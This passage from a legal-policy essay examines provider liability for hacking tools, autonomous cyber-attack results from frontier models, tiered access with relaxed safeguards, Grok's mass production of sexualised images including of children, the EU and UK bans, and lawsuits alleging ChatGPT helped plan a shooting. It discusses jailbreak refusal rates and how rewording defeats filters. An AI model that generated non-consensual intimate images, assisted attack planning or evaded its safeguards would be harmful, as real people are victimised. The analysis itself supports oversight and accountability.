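Even so, news of attacks can change what a supplier believes about how its tool will be used. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that many attackers were using software that directs AI models through an attack. The software's developers had designed it for *red teaming*, in which defenders play the part of an attacker. Under the German rule, attackers' use of this software does not make it a criminal tool. But if a British supplier learned that most of the people asking for it were criminals, and kept supplying it to anyone who asked, the supplier would find it hard to deny believing that criminal use was likely.

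The penetration-testing program passes both tests for an ordinary tool. It does what its user intends, and its main purpose is to help people protect their networks. In Britain, its maker might still be guilty of an offence for supplying it to someone whose plans the maker knew. As with the shopkeeper and the kitchen knife, the maker's guilt would not depend on the tool itself being bad.

### The UK test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

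Nmap gathers information and its user decides what to do next, whereas the newest AI models can plan and carry out a whole attack. On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network without human help (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*). In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended company.

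The new network, Zero Energy, imitates the office systems of an invented company doing sensitive research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps and followed many standard defensive practices. Unlike earlier networks, it has no weak route that the designers planted for models to find. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute spent five months on the network and expected it to stay difficult for some time.

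GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs had a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took the five hours given in the headline and cost $50.

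Some of the conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the released versions. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders. A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, so although they had no login details, they began much like an attacker who already has a foothold inside the company. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, so there was less to find but there were also fewer ways in.

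"Critical" is OpenAI's highest rating for the cyber capabilities of its models. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI rated both Astra models Critical, and the AI Security Institute said its results supported this, particularly on the ability to devise and carry out an attack.

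Because of the configuration mistake, "from start to finish" slightly overstates what the model did. The institute plans to separate the two stages in the next version of the network, starting some runs outside it and others from a foothold inside. But it also describes the results as a lower bound on the model's ability, since passing a test does not show how much more difficult a test the model could have passed.

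The outside evaluator Irregular ran different tests and reached a more cautious conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It found that the model consistently discovered and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. On tasks that involved avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at 51%. This weak result matters more because nobody was watching Zero Energy. The two evaluations are compatible if Irregular sets a higher standard for "hardened" than the institute does. Irregular still judged that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

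### A frontier model under the same laws

None of the four laws clearly forbids supplying such a model, even without safeguards. OpenAI did not design GPT-6.2 Astra primarily for breaking copy protection or for computer crime, the model has an enormous lawful market, and OpenAI does not advertise it to burglars or criminal hackers. The model may be *especially* suitable for crime, in the German court's terms, but that is not enough, because even success in 12 runs out of 12 does not give it a criminal purpose.

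The German law could apply to someone who modifies a model after its release. Suppose a person took a freely available model, trained it to carry out break-ins without refusing, and advertised it on a criminal forum. That person would have modified a program for a criminal purpose, and the advertisement would show that purpose. The original developer's intentions would not exempt the modified version from the law.

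The British offence based on belief is the most awkward for providers. A company that publishes a model for download supplies data in electronic form, and it can argue, as the lecturer can, that it does not think criminal use of any particular copy likely. A company that runs the model on its own computers does not hand out copies, so it may not be supplying an article at all, in which case the offence does not apply. But if running a model for the public counts as supplying it, everyone uses the same article, and someone will almost certainly use it in a crime. Read literally, section 3A might then make every large chatbot company guilty. A court would probably avoid this by considering each customer separately, just as the U.S. Supreme Court refused in *Taamneh* to treat general knowledge about users as help with a particular attack.

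The program code that a chatbot writes for its user is also an article. A human programmer who supplied code to a criminal after being told what it was for would be guilty under section 3A. When a chatbot supplies the code, the provider's staff may never have seen the conversation and so believed nothing about that code, and it is doubtful that a court could count anything in the model as the company's belief. A law that depends on suppliers' beliefs did not have this gap when people wrote all the code.

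One reason not to ban tools just because they are suitable for crime is that defenders need them, and this applies to AI models as much as to nmap. A ban may also fail to keep the tools from criminals. The Chaos Computer Club told the German court that criminals could still get attack software from the internet and from abroad, so the law would mostly hinder people trying to improve security.

That second reason is much weaker for a model that only its provider runs. A criminal can download nmap from dozens of places, but can use GPT-6.2 Astra only through OpenAI or someone who passes on access. OpenAI can monitor how people use the model and refuse a request before any harm happens. Restricting nmap because of its capability would have achieved little, but restricting a powerful hosted model can keep it from at least some of the people who would misuse it. Legislatures have started to regulate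 AI models directly, in some cases by the computing power used to train them, and providers have also introduced their own restrictions.

### One model for two groups of users

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, announced one model under two names. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and everyone can use it. Organisations that want to do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes. The price is also the same, so the benefit of approval is fewer refusals.

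Fable's safeguards are a capability-based restriction. Anthropic limits the help given to everyone who asks about security flaws because of what the model could do for the few who are criminals. With Mythos, Anthropic relaxes the restriction for applicants who provide evidence of a legitimate purpose. Britain's new law on SIM farms has the same structure, with a defence for owners who prove they have a good reason.

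Verification also helps distinguish a penetration tester from a thief when both type the same request, which safeguards cannot do from the conversation alone. When an organisation applies for access, the company can consider other evidence, such as the organisation's line of work, before any request arrives.

But this is mainly evidence of who the user is, and a respectable user can have a bad purpose. Dr Tate ordered his morphine as a registered doctor on the official forms. A provider that approves an organisation and then ignores clear signs of misuse would be in a position similar to the Direct Sales Company's, especially if it had encouraged the customer to do more. Approved access can also end up with someone else. According to Martin, the NCSC found that attackers were getting AI models partly from illegal resellers.

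Thesis9 reports that OpenAI has a similar arrangement, offering a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra to a smaller group of security users through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI keeps monitoring the users it approves. It also refuses a wider range of risky requests from accounts it considers higher risk. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Since some requests still got through, monitoring matters even for users of the restricted version.

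This kind of access changes the result of the user-intent test, which counts Fable's refusals against Fable. Mythos does more of what its users intend, but Anthropic offers the model only to users whose intentions it has some reason to trust. For them, Mythos behaves more like an ordinary tool, and if a user lied to get access, more of the blame for the resulting harm belongs to that user. However, the provider is now also responsible for choosing carefully whom to trust.

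### The cost to defenders

Safeguards that cannot tell a security tester from a criminal will refuse both. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said that it had set the safeguards conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That rate covers all users, including those who write emails or analyse spreadsheets, so it does not show how often the safeguards interrupt legitimate security work, which is the figure that matters. As a hypothetical example, if 20 of every 1,000 sessions involved legitimate security research and the safeguards interrupted all 20 of them plus 20 others, the overall rate would be only 4%.

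Applying for Mythos solves this for an established security company, but Anthropic describes the programme as one for organisations, and many people who look for security flaws don't have an organisation's backing. The German professor could perhaps have applied through his university, but the Linux user with nmap on his home computer would have had little to support an application. Students learning the trade and volunteers who maintain free software that large companies depend on are in a similar position. A private company also decides under its own policy who counts as legitimate. Under section 202c, the security manager needed only an honest purpose to download malicious software for a test, and did not need anyone's approval.

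Refusals matter more if defenders are already at a disadvantage. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September 2026 that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. But software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, which suggests that defenders gain a good deal when they can use these tools.

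The restrictions also may not prevent many of the current attacks. The NCSC said in November that attackers were using cheap *open models*, which anyone can download and run, and that the weaknesses they exploited were not new. Providers cannot vet people who run a model on their own computers. In *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, The Decoder reported the AI Security Institute's finding that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, and that their safeguards are easy to bypass. According to the institute, the gap had been six to ten months in 2025.

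If the gap stays that small, verification delays criminals only by months. The institute cautioned that its finding does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in capability, so the delay could be longer. Even a few months are useful if defenders use the restricted model to find and fix flaws before criminals have anything as good. That only works if enough defenders get access during those months, including those who maintain important software without a company behind them, and the delay becomes less useful with each honest researcher the provider turns away.

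## Undressing apps and general image generators

Laws on hacking tools have to allow for defenders, who need the same abilities as attackers. Hardly anyone has a good reason to make a realistic sexual image of a real person who has not agreed to it, so a ban on such images restricts honest people much less. Deciding what to do about the tools is still hard, because two very different products can make the same illegal picture.

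An *undressing app*, or nudifier, turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic picture of that person naked. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh quotes a post offering readers a look at "your neighbor or a girl you know without clothes". An app sold like this passes the user-intent test but fails the primary-purpose test, whether we look at its design, marketing or use.

The other is a *general image generator*, which makes or edits pictures of almost anything its user describes. People use these for birthday cards and product photographs, but one without safeguards may also turn a photo of a neighbour into a fake nude. The provider never meant it to do that, so an intent-based theory would usually excuse the provider. A capability-based theory would treat the generator like the undressing app, which seems too harsh for a product that people mostly use to make harmless pictures.

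### Grok and the pictures on X

On 29 December 2025 the social media platform X gave its users a feature for altering real photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The feature used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned X. Users could ask Grok's account on X to edit a picture, and it would post the result publicly. Many asked it to undress women and children, or to put them in bikinis or sexual poses.

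Requests rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another that combined a rocket with a woman's undressed body. Conger, Freedman and Thompson found in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from then until 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The feature was already available for the last two of those nine days, so publicity probably mattered as well as capability.

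There are two main estimates of how many of the images were sexual. For *The New York Times*, Conger and colleagues took 525,000 images from the first week of January, used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

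The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million it believed Grok had made between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group, with the help of AI, classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, which suggests a total of about three million. The group also found 101 sexualised images of children, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because that estimate is based on only 101 images, chance alone could make it wrong by about a fifth in either direction.

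The second estimate is higher partly because it includes men and children. The group also counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, it did not look at the original photographs or the requests, or establish who had consented. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves. The three million figure therefore doesn't measure how many images were illegal or unwanted. But even a small fraction of it would be large compared with earlier abuse of this kind. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, though a video takes more work than a one-line request to Grok.

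X first responded in early January, when its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later it said that nobody could use Grok's X account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. It also blocked the feature where such images were illegal, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*.

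After that, Grok ignored most requests for bikinis, though it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not cover Grok's own app and website. Users could still generate sexual content there in private on 22 January, when Conger and colleagues published their article. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X on 15 January.

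Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation in January. It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Governments in India, Malaysia and the United States also began inquiries. But on 19 January, Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported that the tool was still running in the United States with little government intervention.

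### What xAI could switch off

X's warning to its users relies on the user-intent test. The user asked for the picture and Grok made what the user wanted, so by that test the user should answer for it. The users are to blame, but Grok did more than a camera or a photo editor does, because it made the image itself and then published it from its own account.

The result of the primary-purpose test also depends on what we count as the tool. Grok as a whole answers questions on every subject and easily passes. The editing feature probably passes too, since it can also change the background of a holiday photograph. Undressing people was one of many things the feature could do, and Grok had no separate program or button for it that a court could single out, as it could with NVIDIA's scripts.

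But xAI could still separate those requests from the rest. In mid-January it made Grok refuse most of them on X while still allowing other kinds of editing. What a provider can switch off may therefore be a better guide to its responsibility than how its engineers divided up the code. The limit to paying users was much cruder, because it blocked both harmless and harmful requests from people who did not pay and let paying users request the same pictures as before.

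Musk's posts are weak evidence of inducement, because posting a joke picture of oneself does not invite people to undress strangers. The more serious criticism is that xAI made it easy to undress people in images and put little in place to stop it. Undressing tools and forums for fake sexual images had existed for years, so xAI could have predicted the requests.

### The deciding words of the EU ban

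The European Union's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, bans a short list of practices outright. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two more, which began to apply on 2 December, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced. One covers AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

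Michael McNamara, who helped to steer the law through the European Parliament, called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. The text goes further than that. A provider may not put a system on the market if making the forbidden material is "the intended purpose of the AI system", which covers the undressing app. But the ban also applies to a system made for other purposes if it meets both of these conditions:

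- its design, training, capabilities or features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without the user having to make significant technical changes;
- it lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" against that outcome, including ways to correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

The ban therefore covers general image generators without adequate safeguards. The recitals, which are explanatory notes at the start of the law, say that providers may still develop systems technically capable of making such images. They list measures a provider could use, including removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and acting on complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently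 unlikely.

The rule for *deployers*, the Act's term for those who use an AI system in their work, covers only cases where they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. A company that edits holiday brochures with a badly protected generator does not break it, and neither does one that produces a forbidden image by accident. Private individuals are not deployers under the Act, so national criminal law applies to them instead.

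The ban might not cover most of the pictures that made Grok notorious. Its recitals exclude partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity, so it does not cover an ordinary bikini picture of an adult. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) puts the number of nude images made by Grok's users in the thousands, far below the millions in wider estimates. A system that reliably produces such nude images is still unlawful if its safeguards are inadequate.

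Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that for small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. An undressing app with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €70,000, although it is the product that most clearly deserves the ban.

Enforcement may also be weakest against small apps. According to The Brussels Times, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. This matters less for Grok, because the European Commission supervises chatbots whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as AI systems built into very large platforms. National authorities will usually supervise small apps that run on someone else's model.

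### Two British offences

Britain created separate offences for the two kinds of material in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Since 29 June 2026 it has been a crime to make, adapt or supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images", with a maximum sentence of three years. A "thing" can be a program or an online service. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the thing was for that use, so the supplier's private intent is not decisive. A supplier has a defence if it proves it "took all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the thing to make intimate images of someone without consent.

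An undressing app falls within this offence. A general generator normally would not, because no reasonable person would think that its provider supplies it for making intimate images. That could change if the provider learned that very large numbers of people were using it that way and kept offering it unchanged. The provider would then need the defence of having taken "all reasonable steps", which is a demanding standard. A company that introduced an effective filter only after two weeks of public anger would struggle to explain why it could not reasonably have done so earlier.

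The offence for child sexual abuse images, in section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, covers a narrower range of tools but is harsher on people who have them. It applies to a thing "made or adapted for use for creating" such images, or for helping to create them. Possession alone is a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years. Possessors and suppliers have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the thing was. There is no defence of having taken reasonable steps, presumably because no such steps could make the tool safe. As of August, the Act was still marked as awaiting a start date for this offence.

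According to the British government's factsheet, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* targets offenders who take ordinary image models and train them further on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child. Some sell the resulting models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse imagery online, found a web page with links to models that could imitate 128 named victims. It identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before.

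The government says that this offence "will not criminalise AI developers" whose models offenders misuse, so the offence covers only the first half of the EU rule. Under section 72, someone who adapts a model for abuse is guilty, but a company that releases a general generator with no safeguards against abuse images is not, even if the results are just as bad. That company would be breaking the EU ban.

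Testing is a problem for both approaches. A company that wants to know whether its generator can make child abuse images may have to try making one, which is a crime in Britain even with AI. Section 72 has defences for crime prevention, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, but no general defence for developers. Ministers therefore took a power to authorise selected organisations to test models. Hanson (2025) says in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that this power covers child abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and extreme pornography.

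The EU ban makes an exception for child abuse material where national law recognises a defence of acting with lawful authority, and its recitals give testing a system's compliance as an example. In a country without such a defence, providers may not be able to test their safeguards without committing a crime, even though they must have safeguards that demonstrably work.

### Missing safeguards as a basis of responsibility

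The second half of the EU rule holds a provider responsible when it could foresee the harm and could reasonably have prevented it, but did not. This does not fit either of the theories we started with. A provider can break the rule while hoping that nobody will misuse the product, so the rule is not based on intent. Nor is it based on capability alone, because if two companies offered the same model, only the one that left out the safeguards would be breaking the law.

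This is close to negligence, but a negligence claim needs a victim who has suffered harm. The EU ban applies when a provider puts the system on the market, so a regulator can act before anyone is harmed.

The EU ban also clearly departs from the American cases. In *Smith & Wesson* and *Cox*, the Supreme Court held that a company is not responsible for other people's wrongs merely because it failed to prevent them. But the Court was deciding when a company shares in someone else's wrong, while the EU ban gives the provider a duty of its own. The ban also removes much of the reward for indifference that troubled Judge Parker. A provider gains little by ignoring how people use its product, because it must guard against foreseeable misuse, not only misuse it has already seen.

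Such a duty is easier to justify here than for hacking tools, because almost no honest user loses anything when an image generator refuses to undress a named stranger. The EU recitals deal with some of the few exceptions, such as medical images and programs for trying on clothes. The people in the photographs also can't protect themselves except by never being photographed.

A provider could reply that vague duties make companies too cautious. If it refuses a swimwear shop, it loses one customer, while a forbidden image might contribute to a fine of 7% of turnover, so it may block far more than the law requires. "Reasonable and adequate" is vague, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices do not cover the new bans. I expect some overblocking, but it seems tolerable for this kind of image.

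### If no safeguard is complete

A more basic objection is that every safeguard fails sometimes. Users reword their requests, or *jailbreak* the system by tricking it into ignoring its rules. If a provider is responsible whenever a safeguard fails, then every general image generator is unlawful, and the supposed third basis is really a capability-based rule. A paper that AlgorithmWatch (2026) published before the ban was final argued that providers who take appropriate measures, and whose systems do not explicitly facilitate these images, should not be liable for jailbreaks or misuse by others.

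The final text mostly reflects this argument. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus update*, an earlier draft from the Parliament exempted companies with "effective safety measures", which a strict regulator could have read as measures that never fail. The phrase "reasonable and adequate" puts more weight on what the provider did and less on the result. The word "reproducible" also helps, since a picture that one user obtained once by luck is hardly reproducible. However, the safeguards must also "reliably prevent" the material, and a court could read those words as setting a high standard.

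A filter's failure rate alone cannot settle whether the filter is adequate. Suppose a filter stops 99% of forbidden requests and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries once has a 1% chance of getting the picture, but someone who tries a hundred different wordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one. If a million people try once each, the filter lets through about 10,000 pictures and prevents about 990,000. It would be perverse to treat the provider of such a filter like one with no filter.

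Given these numbers, a provider can't rely on a filter alone. It can suspend an account after ninety-nine refused requests, before the user makes the hundredth. It can also learn from complaints which wordings get past the filter. This is why the EU rule requires providers to correct misuse as well as prevent it, and why an unexpected jailbreak is much more excusable on the first day than after a month of reports.

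Grok in early January was far from this borderline. People could openly ask for the pictures, without a jailbreak, and Grok would post them. The refusals xAI introduced later were incomplete, as the leotards showed, but they stopped most of the bikini requests on X. This is good evidence that even an imperfect safeguard would have been worth having from the start.

The objection has more force against models that anyone can download. Their provider cannot suspend a user or update a filter on someone else's computer. The EU recitals allow for this, since the assessment of corrective measures depends partly on how the provider released the system. The ban also covers only what users can do without significant technical modification. Retraining the model on new pictures probably counts as significant, but deleting a separate filter in a minute probably does not. If the safeguard is such a filter,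 the provider has in effect released a model without one.

For a downloadable model, the only lasting safeguard may be to keep the relevant pictures out of the training data, so that it never learns to make convincing nudes. The company then leaves out the capability instead of controlling its use. A hosted service can keep the ability to draw the human body and block its use on a stranger's photograph, but a downloadable model may have to lose some of that ability, even for artists and doctors. A rule about missing safeguards then comes close to a rule about capability.

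## ChatGPT and the shootings in Florida and British Columbia

A regulator can judge a fake nude without knowing who asked for it, but a chatbot's answer about guns may be harmless when the reader is a hunter and dangerous when the reader is planning a murder. After two mass shootings, victims and their families have asked American courts to decide how far a provider must consider who is asking. They say that the attackers had used ChatGPT for months beforehand and that its maker, OpenAI, shares responsibility for the deaths.

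### The conversations before the Florida shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman at Florida State University in Tallahassee killed Tiru Chabba, a manager at a catering company, and Robert Morales, the university's dining director. He wounded five or six other people, depending on the account. Police shot and arrested Phoenix Ikner, a student at the university. Ikner faces two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted murder, according to Claims Journal (2026). He has pleaded not guilty, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*.

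Most of what the public knows about Ikner's chats comes from people who are suing OpenAI. Florida investigators obtained the logs, and Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, describes them in her *Complaint* (2026), filed in May. She alleges that Ikner had hundreds of chats with ChatGPT over several months, many of them about homework, exercise or dating. She also alleges that he wrote that he was lonely and depressed, and that ChatGPT suggested a therapist.

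Joshi says the accused shooter asked ChatGPT about earlier school shootings, how many deaths would bring national news coverage, how to use guns he had photographed, and when the student union was busiest. On the day of the attack, he allegedly asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university and what would happen to the shooter. According to Joshi, ChatGPT answered these questions and never referred the conversations to a human reviewer.

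OpenAI does not deny that Ikner used ChatGPT. It says it found an account linked to him after the shooting and passed the information to police, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *ChatGPT lawsuit* (2026). The dispute is over how to characterise ChatGPT's answers. The answers Joshi quotes at length are impersonal, like an encyclopaedia entry or news analysis. Her more serious allegations are that ChatGPT fed Ikner's delusions and helped convince him that change can require violence. She mostly supports these with her lawyers' description rather than ChatGPT's words, so they are hard to judge until more of the logs are public.

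### An accomplice or a general-purpose tool

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026, after prosecutors reviewed the logs. He said in the announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". The announcement cites a Florida law under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it.

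OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri described ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool, according to Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting*. He said it had given factual answers widely available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal or harmful.

Uthmeier and Pusateri could both be right, because Uthmeier is describing what a person would have understood after reading everything Ikner typed, while Pusateri is describing what each answer contained. If Ikner had asked one librarian about past shootings, another about a shotgun and a third about the student union, none of them would have done anything wrong by answering. But a friend who heard every question, saw the photographs of the guns and was still answering on the last morning might well face charges. Joshi says the conversations would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that Ikner was about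 to hurt people.

Even the friend might be acquitted. Aiding and abetting usually requires an intention to help the crime succeed, as it did for the sellers of sugar and guns, and people sometimes answer alarming questions because they are naive or not listening. A jury could infer the friend's intent from how much the friend knew, but nobody has shown that ChatGPT had any intent. It would probably have given much the same facts to a journalist or a novelist.

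In criminal law, a helper who does not understand what they are helping with is an *innocent agent*. If a poisoner sends an unsuspecting child to deliver a poisoned cake, the law treats the delivery as the poisoner's own act. If ChatGPT did not understand what Ikner was planning, it resembles the child more than the friend, which puts the blame on Ikner. But the comparison doesn't settle whether OpenAI was careless, as an adult in charge of the child might have been.

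Uthmeier cannot prosecute a chatbot. According to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026), he is considering whether OpenAI itself could be criminally liable. Prosecutors would normally have to find someone at the company who knew about the crime and meant to help it. If ChatGPT never escalated the chats, as Joshi alleges, then probably nobody at OpenAI read them in time. ChatGPT received the questions but has no proven intent, so convicting the company of murder would mean combining the information ChatGPT received with the staff's capacity for intent. That would be a large departure from an intent-based theory.

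The subpoenas suggest a more modest inquiry. Investigators asked OpenAI for its policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police, and for lists of its managers and employees. These records could show whether managers recognised this kind of risk and disregarded it, which would be closer to recklessness than to murder.

### The civil suits

People suing for damages do not have to prove that OpenAI wanted anyone to die. Joshi accuses the company of negligence and is also suing Ikner. Two more suits, Askins (2026) and Mall (2026), followed on 14 July and make nearly identical allegations. A survivor, Reese Gourley, sued in August, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026).

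The state of Florida filed its own civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. The state alleges negligence, unfair trade practices, public nuisance and product liability violations (Rohrer, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI, citing FSU shooting*). It claims that ChatGPT "proactively aids, abets, and promotes dangerous activities" (Route Fifty, 2026, *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*).

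Part of this suit does not depend on who is responsible for a shooting. According to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*, the complaint opens with a screenshot in which OpenAI describes ChatGPT as "built with safety in mind", followed by a footnote reading "Not so". If OpenAI misled customers about its product, it is responsible for those statements, just as a knife maker would be responsible for advertising a brittle blade as unbreakable, even though a knife is an ordinary tool.

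In September a federal judge sent the state's suit back to the Florida courts, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026). OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss Joshi's suit that month, and in October it made the same request in three other suits over the shooting. By early December there were no reports of a ruling on either motion, or of criminal charges against the company.

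### What OpenAI could have known

OpenAI argues that it could not have known what Ikner was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi replies that it should have built a system that would notice. She lists safeguards that she says OpenAI knew about, including software that looks for the intent behind a question, memory that tracks warning signs across conversations, and human review of ambiguous cases. She also alleges that shortly before the shooting ChatGPT mentioned that Ikner had recently become a Christian, which suggests it already had some memory.

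Noticing one dangerous user among millions is harder than it looks in hindsight. In an invented example, 100 out of 100 million users are planning an attack, and a filter catches 99 of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users. It flags about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is dangerous. Many of the rest will be novelists, worried parents or people with a morbid interest in crime.

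This is a good reason not to send every automatic warning to the police, but a much weaker reason not to have a person read the most worrying conversations. A company of OpenAI's size could afford to do that. Joshi only has to show that a reasonably careful company would have looked at Ikner's conversations, not that OpenAI could have been certain about him.

Her allegations about rushed safety testing are less relevant. Two of the models she discusses came out the day before the shooting, too late to have shaped months of conversation. She also alleges that people inside OpenAI warned in 2024 that GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, was flattering and manipulative. That would be more relevant if Ikner was using GPT-4o.

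### Whether OpenAI owed the victims anything

A company can be negligent only towards people it had a duty to protect. OpenAI says it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. American law does not generally require people to report or prevent other people's crimes, and the Supreme Court relied on a similar idea when it refused to treat gun makers as accomplices.

Joshi answers partly that OpenAI took on a duty voluntarily, because its stated mission is to benefit "all of humanity". This is not very convincing. If ambitious mission statements created a legal duty to everyone on earth, companies would stop publishing them, and those that had promised nothing would be safest from lawsuits.

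Joshi's stronger argument is that OpenAI had to use reasonable care in designing and distributing ChatGPT. A man who overhears a stranger making threats in a bar usually has no legal duty to call the police. If the stranger asks him for help with the plan, he may still be free to tell no one, but he should not help. OpenAI's argument about warnings addresses only a failure to report, but Joshi also alleges that ChatGPT helped.

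### Whether ChatGPT is a product

Product liability does not require bad intent, so it matters whether ChatGPT is legally a product. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a product and therefore cannot be a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

Another Florida case had already raised this question. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her teenage son died by suicide, alleging that its chatbots had pushed him towards it. The company's Character.AI service lets people talk to invented characters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge granted the company's motion to dismiss only in part, as Garcia (2025) noted in testimony to the US Senate. The judge treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations.

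If other judges follow *Garcia*, they would have to separate Joshi's claims about the app's design from her claims about its content. The lack of any route from an alarming conversation to a human reviewer looks like part of the design, so her product claim is probably strongest there. It is probably weakest on what ChatGPT wrote, such as the answer about the student union, which looks like content, much like a sentence in a guidebook.

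The two are not easy to separate, because most safeguards work by stopping particular answers. A complaint about a missing safeguard is therefore often also a complaint about an answer. A plaintiff could describe the same exchange as a harmful statement or as a failed filter, and her lawyers will naturally choose the second.

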